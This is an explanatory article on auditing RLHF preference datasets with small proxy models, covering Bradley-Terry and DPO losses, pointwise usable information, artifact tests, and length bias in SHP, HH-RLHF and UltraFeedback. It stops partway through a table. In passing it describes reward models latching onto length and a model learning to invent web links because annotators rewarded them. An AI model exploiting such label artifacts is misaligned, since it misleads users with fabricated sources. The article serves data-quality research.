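# Auditing preference datasets with small models before training large ones

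## What is a preference dataset, and why audit it with a small model?

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers use these datasets to tune a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text, so that it answers in ways people favour. The marks come from people or from another language model. Some are wrong, some are arbitrary, and some follow a pattern that has little to do with which response is better.

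Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) note in *Data Checklist* that people usually examine a dataset only after a model trained on it has gone wrong. It is cheaper to train a small model on the data first and study what it learns. This small model is usually called the proxy model, and the larger model that the developer wants to train is the target model.

### From one pair to a training signal

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes a pair that shows the form. The prompt asks for help understanding how US presidential elections work. One response apologizes and suggests trying Google. The other fluently explains the Electoral College and claims a government website as its source, but it gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win. The real total is 538.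 The apology is ranked first because the fluent answer is misleading. Researchers wrote this pair for an evaluation set, but a training pair has the same parts.

To learn from it, a computer needs numbers. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score, the reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, then turns two rewards into the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

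P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen ("winning") response, y_l the rejected ("losing") one, and r(x, y) the reward for response y to prompt x. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. It is 0.5 when they are equal, 0.73 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, and 0.88 when it is higher by 2.

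Training a reward model means lowering this loss:

L_R = −E[ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ) ]

The symbol φ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model, and E for the average over all pairs in the dataset. Suppose a reward model scores the fluent election answer two points above the apology. It then gives the recorded label a probability of only 0.12, and the loss on that pair is 2.13. With the scores the other way round the loss would be 0.13. (The scores are invented, but the mistake is real: Bai and colleagues' preference models strongly favoured the fluent answer.)

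Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback: earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before preference training. For any reward function they write down the language model that would best meet this goal, then solve the equation backwards for the reward. The result is β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, that extra term cancels, which leaves the DPO loss:

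L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

In this formula, π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the frozen reference model. The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the trained model close to the reference. The quantity β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) is the implicit reward of a response. When the trained model starts as a copy of the reference, every implicit reward is initially zero, so every pair starts with a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

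Both losses give the most weight to pairs on which the model currently disagrees with the label. This is sensible if the labels are right, but if a label is wrong and the model has the order right, the mislabeled pair gets a large weight. Neither loss accounts for why a response was preferred, so a correct fact and a pleasing layout count equally as long as they predict the label. Reward accuracy, the common measure of success, doesn't account for this either, because it is the share of pairs on which the chosen response gets the higher reward.

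### Four datasets and the flaws of their making

To build HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold text conversations with language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and pick one of two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, workers picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so their choices are reversed for training. The core set holds 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant, and vetted them by spot-checking their writing rather than their labels. They later measured agreement between workers and Anthropic's researchers at about 63%, which they considered poor. Workers also often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Because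 each conversation continued from the reply the worker had picked, the harmlessness dialogues drifted towards harm, which Bai and colleagues believe made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

Stanford's SHP dataset was built without hired annotators. Its Hugging Face page, *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, lists 385,000 preferences in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. Each pair consists of two comments on one Reddit post, and the chosen comment is the one that scored higher despite being posted later. Stevens (2023), in *Predicting Helpful Responses*, explains that the later comment had less visibility, so its higher score is better evidence that readers preferred it. *Data Checklist* describes the order the other way round, but the dataset's own page is the better authority. The time order accounts for exposure, but an upvote is still not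 a judgement of helpfulness, since Reddit users can vote for a joke or a popular opinion, and nobody asked them to compare the two comments.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* using GPT-4 as the annotator instead of people. They gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and preference pairs come from comparing the scores. The pool included strong and weak models from the same family so that a family's style would not always go with good answers. On 400 comparisons, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, GPT-4 matched individual human annotators 59.7% of the time, with ties allowed and chance at 33%. The humans matched one another in 55% to 58% of cases, so GPT-4 agreed with people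 about as often as they agreed with each other. The bigger concern is relying on a single judge, because different people's errors partly cancel, while a bias of GPT-4 recurs throughout the dataset, where a model can learn it. Cui and colleagues warn that AI judges can favour certain answer positions, lengths and styles.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is a small, heavily checked dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three annotators graded every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that rise came from clearer guidelines and the removal of unreliable annotators. Some came from the selection itself, because the team collected up to five gradings per response, kept the three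 in closest agreement, and then dropped the samples (about 10%) where annotators still differed by more than two points. In all, the team discarded about half of the annotations. The length of a response hardly correlates with its helpfulness grade (0.08), which is a good sign. But the team also removed coding and non-English prompts, which its annotators could not judge, and the disagreement filter must have removed some pairs on which careful people differ.

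In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) give a rough idea of how much trouble remains in such data. They scored five open DPO datasets with an independent reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter language model. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback, it gave the chosen response the higher reward in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The remaining pairs are not necessarily all mislabeled, because the reward model also makes mistakes and some of the response pairs are nearly identical.

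### What an audit looks for

An audit of a preference dataset checks for two problems. One is poor learnability, which means that a given kind of model still predicts held-out labels badly after training on the dataset. If a coin toss decided every label, no model of any size could beat 50% accuracy. Real labels come closest to random when the two responses are about equally good. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that such comparisons have no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two outputs are similar, and that labelers who are trying to be consistent still disagree.

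The rate at which people agree with one another gives a rough idea of how well a model can be expected to predict preferences. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites human agreement of 76% for summaries and 73% for responses to general instructions. The papers it draws on report a range of figures. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three labelers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, and individual rates ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 85% on the easiest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced its training data and 77.3% among a separate group. Later figures are not far from this range. *HREF* (2024) reports an average of 67% over 11 kinds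 of instruction, and *RMB* (2024) reports 70% for helpfulness, though 86% for harmlessness.

These rates limit how accurately any model can predict the labels, though the limit can be higher than the agreement rate. Suppose two annotators from the same pool agree on 73% of pairs. If everyone agrees on some pairs and the rest are coin tosses, the best possible predictor of one annotator's label is right 73% of the time. If every pair has the same moderate chance of dissent, the best possible score is about 84%, because a model can learn the majority view and be wrong only on the dissenting labels. The actual limit lies somewhere between the two. A proxy model with a reward accuracy of 72% may therefore have learned most of what there is to learn, and a score of 95% on data of this kind would be suspicious.

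An annotation artifact could produce such a score. This is a feature that predicts the label because of how people collected the data, not because it makes a response better. The dead links in HH-RLHF are a plausible example. If workers rewarded links often enough without clicking on them, "contains a link" predicts the label, and a model trained on those labels learns to invent links. Researchers have studied response length more than any other artifact. Artifacts raise reward accuracy, which makes a dataset look better than it is, so a developer who checks only for poor learnability will pass the worst cases.

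### What the small model has to get right

The reason to audit with a small model is to save compute. Djuhera and colleagues name heavy compute requirements as a main reason why systematic comparisons of preference datasets are scarce, because a fair comparison needs a separate training run for every combination of dataset and model. A small proxy model makes many such runs feasible, but its findings are worth acting on only if the problem it detects is really in the data and matters to the target model.

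Either can fail without the other. A small model that does not know how many electors there are has no good way to order the election pair, so its failure would look the same as if the label were bad, even though the label is fine and a larger model might learn from it. A flaw can also be real but do the target model little harm. A large model may pick up a pattern too subtle for the proxy, in which case a clean audit is weaker evidence than it seems. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, RLHF lowered small models' scores on a wide range of standard language tests, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on the same tests when they had no worked examples in the prompt. They warn that naively extrapolating from work on small models alone could be misleading. Most of the direct evidence on proxies for preference data concerns targets of only 7 to 14 billion parameters.

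How closely the small and large models must agree depends on what the audit is for. A developer can use the small model as a proxy to score single pairs, then remove or relabel the worst. This use requires the closest agreement, since the same individual pairs have to be hard for both models. Zhang and colleagues scored pairs this way with T5-base, a language model of well under a billion parameters, before training the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B on what was left. Their score is based on usable information, which measures how much a given family of models can reduce uncertainty about the label by using the input. Xu and colleagues defined it for whole datasets in 2019, and *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) added a version for single examples.

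Testing a named feature is less demanding. The developer gives the proxy only that feature, such as the difference in length or the swear words in each response, and checks whether the proxy can still predict the label. If it can, the pattern is in the data, though the target model may or may not learn it. This method can only test features that somebody has thought of.

A proxy can also rank whole datasets to help a developer choose which one to buy, collect or train on. Shen and colleagues compared four datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, by training reward models of 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on each. The proxy can be wrong about many pairs, and even about how good each dataset is in absolute terms, as long as it ranks the datasets in the same order as the large model. Random errors on single pairs tend to average out over a dataset, but consistent errors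 don't, for instance if the proxy handles code badly and one of the datasets is mostly code.

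## How does a small model measure whether preferences can be learned?

The obvious test of learnability is to train the proxy on some of the pairs and measure its accuracy in predicting the labels of the rest. Accuracy is a useful but crude score, because it is the same whether the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. It also has no fixed value for a model that learns nothing from the input. If 70% of the labels are the same, such a model can still reach 70%. Usable information avoids both problems by measuring how many bits of uncertainty about the label the input removes for the model. It is zero when the input doesn't help the model predict the label.

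### Why the answer depends on the model

Mutual information, from Claude Shannon's information theory, measures how much one thing reveals about another, but it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* uses encryption to show why this assumption is a problem. If someone encrypted every response in a preference dataset, the mutual information between text and labels would stay the same, because such a reader could decrypt the text. But a real language model trained on the encrypted version would learn almost nothing.

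Usable information therefore starts from a particular family of models, V, and counts only what members of that family can extract. V might be every model that fine-tuning T5-base can produce. The definition, which comes from Xu and colleagues, uses two measures of uncertainty:

H_V(Y) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[ −log₂ f[∅](Y) ]

H_V(Y|X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[ −log₂ f[X](Y) ]

Here Y is the label, X is the input, and f[X](Y) is the probability that model f gives to the recorded label after reading the input. The symbol ∅ stands for an empty input, and inf for the lowest value that the family can reach. H_V(Y) is the uncertainty of the best model that has to guess blind. H_V(Y|X) is the uncertainty of the best model that can read the input. Usable information is the difference:

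I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

For preference data, the input is a prompt with two responses, A and B, and the label records which one the annotator chose. If A is chosen in half of the pairs, the label has exactly 1 bit of uncertainty without the input, so the usable information lies between 0 and 1 bit. It can't be negative because the family V must include models that ignore the input. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition if fine-tuning can change all their parameters. The usable information is zero when the input and the label are unrelated. If V contained every possible function, it would equal Shannon's mutual information.

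In the election pair, for instance, the text is much help only to a model that has learned the number of electors. If one model family contains another, and both can match the overall frequency of the labels, the data are at least as easy for the larger family. But this guarantee doesn't cover a proxy and its target, since T5-base is not a special case of Mistral-7B.

Processing the text, for example by decrypting it, can increase usable information but not mutual information. The input can also be a single feature of the text, as in tests for annotation artifacts.

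### From two fine-tuned copies to a score for each pair

Nobody can search a whole family for its best member. Ordinary training is a workable substitute, because the standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the same quantity that the definition minimizes. The procedure in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* needs only two training runs:

1. Set some of the labelled pairs aside as held-out data.
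2. Fine-tune one copy of the proxy on the remaining pairs, with both text and labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy on the same labels, with an empty string in place of the text. This copy can learn only how frequent each label is.
4. For each held-out pair, compare the log-probabilities that the two copies give to the recorded label.

The result for a single pair is its pointwise V-information, or PVI:

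PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

In this formula, g is the copy trained on empty inputs and g′ is the copy trained on the text. The average PVI over all held-out pairs estimates the dataset's usable information.

Suppose the labels are balanced, so the empty-input copy gives each label a probability of 0.5. If the copy that reads the text gives the recorded label a probability of 0.8, the PVI is log₂(0.8 / 0.5) = +0.68 bits. If it gives the recorded label only 0.2, the PVI is log₂(0.2 / 0.5) = −1.32 bits. A wrong prediction therefore subtracts more than an equally confident correct one adds. The PVI of a pair can't exceed +1 bit, but it has no lower limit, and a probability of 0.01 on the recorded label gives −5.64 bits. A model that always gives 0.8 to the label it predicts and is right four times out of five averages 0.28 bits.

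A negative PVI means that the input made the model less confident in the recorded label. With balanced labels, this happens exactly when the model gives the other response a higher probability. With unbalanced labels, PVI can be negative even when the model's prediction is right. For example, if 70% of the labels are "A" and the model gives a pair labelled "A" a probability of 0.6, the prediction is right but the PVI is −0.22. This is a good reason to shuffle the order of the responses before an audit, and not to borrow thresholds from other kinds of data. In the three text-classification datasets that the paper examines, predictions start to go wrong at a PVI of about 0.5 bits, but for balanced preference pairs the threshold is zero.

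A pair's PVI depends on the dataset it belongs to. In the paper's example, the sentence "That was great!" with the label "positive" could come from restaurant reviews or film reviews, and its PVI would be different in each. A preference pair's PVI also changes when the data around it change. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer who removes the low-scoring pairs can't find the usable information in the rest by averaging their old scores. The developer has to train a new model to measure it.

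A developer could compare parts of a dataset by averaging PVI over each part, for example to see whether the coding pairs or the cooking pairs are harder for the proxy. These averages are not the usable information of each part, because the proxy learned from the whole dataset and might do better on a part if it had trained on that part alone.

### How the estimate can go wrong

Most of the evidence on how reliable these estimates are comes from text classification. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* relies mainly on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Four small language models were trained on SNLI for ten epochs, or passes through the data. For the first three epochs, they gave similar estimates of usable information on the test set. The estimates then diverged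 and fell, and every model's estimate was lowest at the tenth epoch, although test accuracy had slipped only slightly from its peak.

The cause was overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples. The models became less certain of the right answer long before they began to pick the wrong one. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 in the probability of the recorded label increases the loss by 0.58 bits without changing the prediction. Training the proxy for too long therefore makes the data look harder than they are. Scoring pairs that the proxy was trained on makes the data look easier than they are, because the model may have memorized their labels.

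Too little training data also lowers the estimate. The paper's check is to train on growing fractions of the data and see whether the estimate levels off before all the data is used. On SNLI it did, where 80% of the training set gave the same estimate, on average, as the full set. That result doesn't carry over to a preference dataset as small as HelpSteer2, so an auditor would have to repeat the check there. Small proxies have one advantage because the theoretical bounds on the estimation error are tighter for simpler model families.

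Individual scores also vary with the random choices made in training. Across four runs of BERT-base on SNLI that differed only in their random seed, the PVI scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.90. But SNLI is an easy dataset, from which Zhang and colleagues report that T5-base extracts 0.969 bits of usable information, out of a possible 1.58 for three equally common labels. Scores are noisier when a dataset has less usable information, and with none, the correlation between runs should be close to zero. Preference data have less usable information than SNLI, so a single run is a weak basis for judging individual pairs.

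### What 0.117 bits means

Zhang and colleagues found that T5-base could extract 0.117 bits from SHP, the dataset of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. To turn this into an accuracy, assume that the labels are balanced, that the model is equally confident about every pair, and that it is calibrated, meaning that it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. With confidence p, the usable information is then

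I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.70 this comes to 0.119 bits, so 0.117 bits corresponds to an accuracy of about 70%.

Real models are more confident about some pairs than others, which makes the conversion less exact. A calibrated model that was certain about 11.7% of the pairs and assigned 50% probabilities to the rest would also extract 0.117 bits, but its accuracy would be only 56%. At this level of information, a calibrated model can be at most 70% accurate. An overconfident model can be more accurate than its bits suggest. If it is right 75% of the time but always assigns its choice a 90% probability, it extracts only 0.06 bits, whereas it would extract 0.19 if it assigned 75%.

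One bit is not a realistic target either, because people disagree. When annotators agree on 73% of pairs, a model could extract at most 0.46 bits per pair if all the disagreement comes from pairs on which they choose at random, and 0.36 bits if it is spread evenly across pairs. Compared with these limits, T5-base extracts a quarter to a third of the available information. The comparison is rough because SHP's labels come from votes, not from annotators with a known rate of agreement.

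Zhang and colleagues count a dataset as learnable if the estimate is above 0.01 bits. This threshold is low, since a model with 56% accuracy would exceed it under the same assumptions as before. A developer can use it to check whether the proxy learns anything from the data, but not whether the labels are good enough to pay for.

They also report 0.0247 bits for UltraFeedback, about a fifth of the figure for SHP, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing. Zhang and colleagues use two tasks. In the first, the model reads both responses and predicts a binary label. In the second, it reads the prompt and predicts the chosen response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and its PVI is an average over those tokens. The second task doesn't use the rejected response, so it measures how much a prompt helps to predict a good answer rather than how well a model can distinguish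 a better answer from a worse one.

The SHP figure is for the binary task, but Zhang and colleagues don't say which task the UltraFeedback figure is for. One clue is that the UltraFeedback training set shrank from 61,000 pairs to 34,000 when they removed all pairs with a negative PVI. If the task was binary and the labels balanced, T5-base preferred the wrong response in about 44% of pairs. This fits 0.0247 bits well, since a calibrated model with that much information could be right at most 59% of the time. But a token-by-token score could also be negative for many pairs, so the task remains uncertain and these figures aren't a sound basis for ranking the two datasets.

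### Measuring difficulty during DPO training

PVI needs a model trained as a classifier. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the implicit reward from DPO training to measure how hard a pair is to learn.

Their *learned step* is the point in training after which the model reliably prefers the chosen response. Write r_t(x, y) for the implicit reward of a response after t training steps. The learned step is then

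LS = min { t₀ : r_t(x, y_w) − r_t(x, y_l) > 0.4 for all t > t₀ }

A gap of 0.4 corresponds to a Bradley-Terry probability of 0.60 that the chosen response is better. A pair counts as learned only once its gap stays above 0.4 for the rest of training. Gao and colleagues measure this only on held-out pairs, because the learned step for a training pair would partly reflect when that pair came up in training.

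To test whether preference pairs are learned in a stable order, the researchers trained four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten different samples of the training data each, and tracked 300 UltraFeedback test pairs across the 40 runs. Some pairs were learned almost at once and others only after hundreds of steps, and the order was much the same from run to run. This suggests that a pair's difficulty doesn't depend only on the particular run. But finding the learned step, the point in training at which a pair is learned, takes a lot of computation because every held-out pair has to be evaluated after every model update.

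Their cheaper measure is *validation loss*, which is the DPO loss on a pair for a finished model that never trained on it:

VL = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

A high validation loss indicates that a pair is hard to learn. For each of four models, Gao and colleagues compared the ranking of pairs by average validation loss with the ranking by average learned step. The rank correlations were between 0.923 and 0.934, so validation loss, which takes less compute, gives nearly the same ranking. This close agreement is partly expected, since both measures use the same implicit reward and averaging over runs removes much of the noise. It also doesn't show whether the pairs at the bottom of the ranking are bad data.

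DPO validation loss can be converted to bits, like PVI. This needs no empty-input copy of the model, because DPO compares the scores of two responses. A model with no information would score them equally, so its probability is always 0.5. The loss converts to bits as 1 − VL / 0.693, so a loss of 0.69 is worth 0 bits, 0.13 is worth +0.82, and 2.13 is worth −2.07. Ranking pairs by a given model's loss is therefore the same as ranking them by its bits. The bit values are less trustworthy here, because the constant β scales every implicit reward, and nothing guarantees that the resulting probabilities are calibrated.

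A single split into training and held-out data would leave most pairs without a fair score, because the model would have trained on them. Gao and colleagues instead divide the dataset randomly into two halves, train a copy of the starting model on each half with DPO, and use each copy to score the other half. They do this three times with new random splits, so six training runs give every pair three scores, which are averaged to get its validation loss. Using more scoring models gave better results when they later ranked pairs by this loss to select training data, but they settled on six to limit compute.

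Six runs on half the data add up to three full passes through the dataset before the intended training begins. The scoring models in the main experiments were also copies of the target, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so those experiments were not small-model audits. A developer can follow the same steps with a smaller model. The scores are meant for ranking pairs within one dataset and should be used only for that, since validation loss can be a poor guide to the quality of the final model.

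### What a low score leaves undecided

A negative PVI or a high validation loss shows that the model and the label disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Zhang and colleagues read the eight pairs with the lowest PVI in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and judged three mislabelled and three ambiguous. In one pair, a user asks how to get a fake licence plate so that the police can't find them. The chosen reply claims that many governments sell fake plates, and the rejected one asks whether the user is hiding from the police. The pair's PVI of −1.92 means that T5-base gave the recorded label a probability of about 13%, and the model was probably right. But eight pairs from the extreme end of one dataset are weak evidence about the thousands of less extreme ones.

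A correctly labelled pair can also be hard. If the proxy scores the fluent answer higher in the election pair, the correct label gets a strongly negative score, and that score alone doesn't distinguish the pair from the one about the licence plate.

A score near zero, unlike a strongly negative one, means that the model found nothing in the text that helped it predict the label. The two responses may be equally good, which would make the label nearly random. The topic may be so rare in the dataset that the proxy had too few examples to learn what annotators wanted. Or the proxy may be too weak to detect a difference that a larger model could easily detect. UltraFeedback may be an example of the last case. If its 0.0247 bits do come from the binary task, T5-base can't have done much better than chance, yet Mistral-7B reached a reward accuracy of 72% after Zhang and colleagues trained it on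 the same dataset with DPO. A developer who had seen only the T5-base result might have discarded labels that a larger model could learn.

Further runs can narrow the possibilities. If usable information is still rising as the training set grows, the proxy needs more data. If it jumps with a somewhat larger proxy, the original one was too weak. If neither change helps, noisy labels become more likely, but the proxies may still all lack knowledge that only a much larger model would have. Having people relabel a sample of the low-scoring pairs may then be the least expensive way to get more evidence.

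## How does a small model reveal annotation artifacts?

To test for an annotation artifact, a developer trains the small model on only the suspected feature of each pair, such as the difference in length. With only word counts as input, the model can't assess whether a response is correct, polite or on topic. If it still predicts held-out labels better than a model with no input, length predicts the label.

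Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into ten tests, modelled on the unit tests that programmers use to check their code one small claim at a time. They first tried the tests on text-classification data with known artifacts. In SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, T5-base extracted 0.289 bits from only the words that the two sentences share. That is almost 30% of the 0.969 bits in the full text, although the words that differ ought to decide the answer. In tweets labelled for hate speech, a hand-picked list of offensive words supplied 0.563 of the 0.649 bits that another small model, DistilGPT2, could use.

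### Ten tests in five pairs

Eight of the ten tests use an altered version of the input X. Φ(X) contains only the suspected feature, and Φ′(X) contains everything else. If the feature is swearing, Φ(X) masks every word except the swear words, and Φ′(X) masks only the swear words.

Some of the tests also need a conditional form of usable information, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021. It measures how much the full text adds for a model that already has the feature:

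I_V(X → Y | Φ(X)) = H_V(Y | Φ(X)) − H_V(Y | Φ(X) ∪ {X})

The first term is the remaining uncertainty of the best model that reads only the feature, and the second is that of the best model that reads the feature and the full text, joined into one string.

The ten tests form five opposite pairs, one for each quantity estimated. In each pair, one test passes if the estimate is above 0.01 bits, and the other passes if it is below.

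| Quantity | Passes above 0.01 bits | Passes below 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|
| I_V(X → Y) | Viability: the input helps to predict the label | Unviability: the input is no help |
| I_V(Φ(X) → Y) | Applicability: the feature alone helps | Inapplicability: the feature alone is no help |
| I_V(Φ′(X) → Y) | Non-exclusivity: the rest of the input helps too | Exclusivity: the rest is no help |
| I_V(X → Y ∣ Φ(X)) | Insufficiency: the full text adds something to the feature | Sufficiency: the full text adds nothing |
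| I_V(X → Y ∣ Φ′(X)) | Necessity: some information is only in the feature | Redundancy: the rest of the input already has it all |

The threshold is above zero because the estimate can be slightly positive or negative even when the true value is zero. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.01 bits, but developers can change it.

The developer decides which test of each pair the data should pass, so a pass isn't necessarily desirable. For a hate-speech filter, swear words should be applicable, because they signal some hate speech, but insufficient, because much hate speech contains none. The tweets pass the insufficiency test at a threshold of 0.01 bits but fail at 0.1, which would be a reasonable setting for a developer who wants to be sure that no single feature dominates.

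Running all ten tests on one feature takes six fine-tuned copies of the small model. Each copy gets a different input: an empty string, the full text, the feature alone, the rest of the text, the full text plus the feature, or the full text plus the rest of the text. Each additional feature takes four more copies.

A feature can be necessary without being applicable, although Zhang and colleagues describe necessity as the stronger condition. For example, half of a dataset's prompts might ask for one line and half for a detailed explanation, with annotators always picking the response of the right length. The longer response then wins half of the time, so the length difference alone doesn't predict the labels and length is inapplicable. But length is still necessary, because nobody could predict the labels without it. A developer who ran only the applicability test would wrongly conclude that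 length didn't affect the labels.

### What length explains in Reddit votes

The full set of length tests used SHP, the dataset of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, with T5-base as the small model. The feature was the difference in word count between the two comments. To remove this difference, Zhang and colleagues repeated the shorter comment until it was as long as the other.

| Test | Bits | Result | Meaning |
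|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | 0.117 | Pass | T5-base can learn something from the pairs |
| Applicability | 0.066 | Pass | The length difference alone helps to predict the vote |
| Sufficiency | 0.069 | Fail | The text has useful information beyond length |
| Exclusivity | 0.031 | Fail | The text is still useful when the lengths are equal |
| Necessity | 0.073 | Pass | Some information is lost when the lengths are equal |

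Length alone gives T5-base more than half as much information about the vote as the whole text does, 0.066 bits compared with 0.117. Under the assumptions used earlier to convert bits to accuracy, these values correspond to about 65% and 70% correct predictions, so reading the full text adds only about five points. Length works best on pairs with a large difference in word count, where it often predicts the vote correctly and the text adds almost nothing.

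The applicability and sufficiency values add up to 0.135 bits, which is more than the 0.117 bits in the full text. This looks impossible, because the length difference is already contained in the text. Writing out the two quantities shows where the extra comes from:

[H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Φ(X))] + [H_V(Y | Φ(X)) − H_V(Y | Φ(X) ∪ {X})] = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Φ(X) ∪ {X})

The middle terms cancel, so the sum is the information T5-base can use when it gets both the text and the length difference. A reader with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from being given the difference, since it could count the words itself. But giving T5-base the difference spares it from counting the words of two long comments and subtracting, which it finds hard. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that a feature can't create information but can make it more usable.

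Estimation error may also account for some of the difference. By the same algebra, exclusivity and necessity should add up to the information in the full text joined to its equal-length version. That total can't be less than 0.117 bits, because a model can ignore the extra copy, but the reported values add up to only 0.104. The estimates are therefore inconsistent by at least 0.013 bits, which is more than the threshold for passing or failing a test. The results for length are probably safe, since the smallest is three times the threshold, but a feature that scored 0.015 bits would need repeated runs before anyone acted on it.

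Repetition could also distort the exclusivity value of 0.031 bits. A comment that starts again from the beginning was the shorter one, so a model could learn to recognize the repetition and recover part of the length difference, which would inflate the value. The repetition also makes the text strange, which could lower the value, and the results don't separate the two effects.

Zhang and colleagues ran two of the tests on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose between replies written by language models. Length alone gave 0.037 bits, and the full text added 0.079. They conclude that the length artifact is more prevalent in web data than in crowdsourced data, but this is a guess because they compared only one dataset of each kind. Reddit comments might differ more in length than two replies from similar models do, which would give length more chances to influence the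 choice.

### Rare words, swear words and other languages

Zhang and colleagues expected word choice to matter in SHP as well. They measured the average rarity of each response's words in the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English. This feature gave T5-base only 0.006 bits, so it failed the applicability test. It passed in some forums that call for specialist knowledge, such as *askscience* and *askcarguys*. But the best score for any forum was only 0.0286 bits, and another forum scored −0.0861. The feature may work in the opposite direction there, or the forum may have too few pairs for a stable estimate. Either way, the scores for single forums are weak evidence.

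One audit of the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF reduced each pair of responses to the words that appear on a list of 1,383 profanities. Profanity was applicable but not sufficient, meaning that it helped predict the label but could not predict it alone. A developer should want this result. If profanity had been no help, the dataset would have missed an important kind of harmful speech, and if it had been enough, annotators would have been treating harm as little more than bad language.

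In UltraFeedback, Zhang and colleagues noticed that many examples with non-English text were poor translations. When they removed the English words, the remaining text gave T5-base 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0247 for the full text. They call UltraFeedback a monolingual dataset in practice. That may be right, but T5-base learned mostly from English text, so it would find little in the other languages even if the labels there were excellent. The value is also an average over the whole dataset, so if only a small share of pairs contain other languages, it will be close to zero however informative those pairs are. A developer who wants a multilingual model should repeat the test with a multilingual proxy on only the multilingual pairs.

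Another UltraFeedback test checks the method itself. GPT-4's scores determine the labels, so the text should add no information once a model has the difference between the two scores. With flan-t5-xl, a larger relative of T5-base, the text added 0.0026 bits, close to the correct answer of zero. This is an easy case, though, because the scores leave hardly any uncertainty about the labels.

### How length takes over a reward model

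The tests show that the data contains a pattern that a model could use. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much reward models use such a pattern. Its reward models had 7 billion parameters, too many to count as small proxies, but the same measurements would work on a model of any size.

The researchers used three helpfulness datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, labeled by people. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum StackExchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies from a language model that was told to be helpful in one reply and unhelpful in the other. For each dataset, the researchers calculated how often the longer response was the preferred one. They then measured how closely a trained reward model's scores correlated with length across eight responses to the same prompt. Finally,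 they removed pairs until longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often at every length difference, and trained again on the balanced data.

| Dataset | Accuracy of picking the longer response | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
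| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

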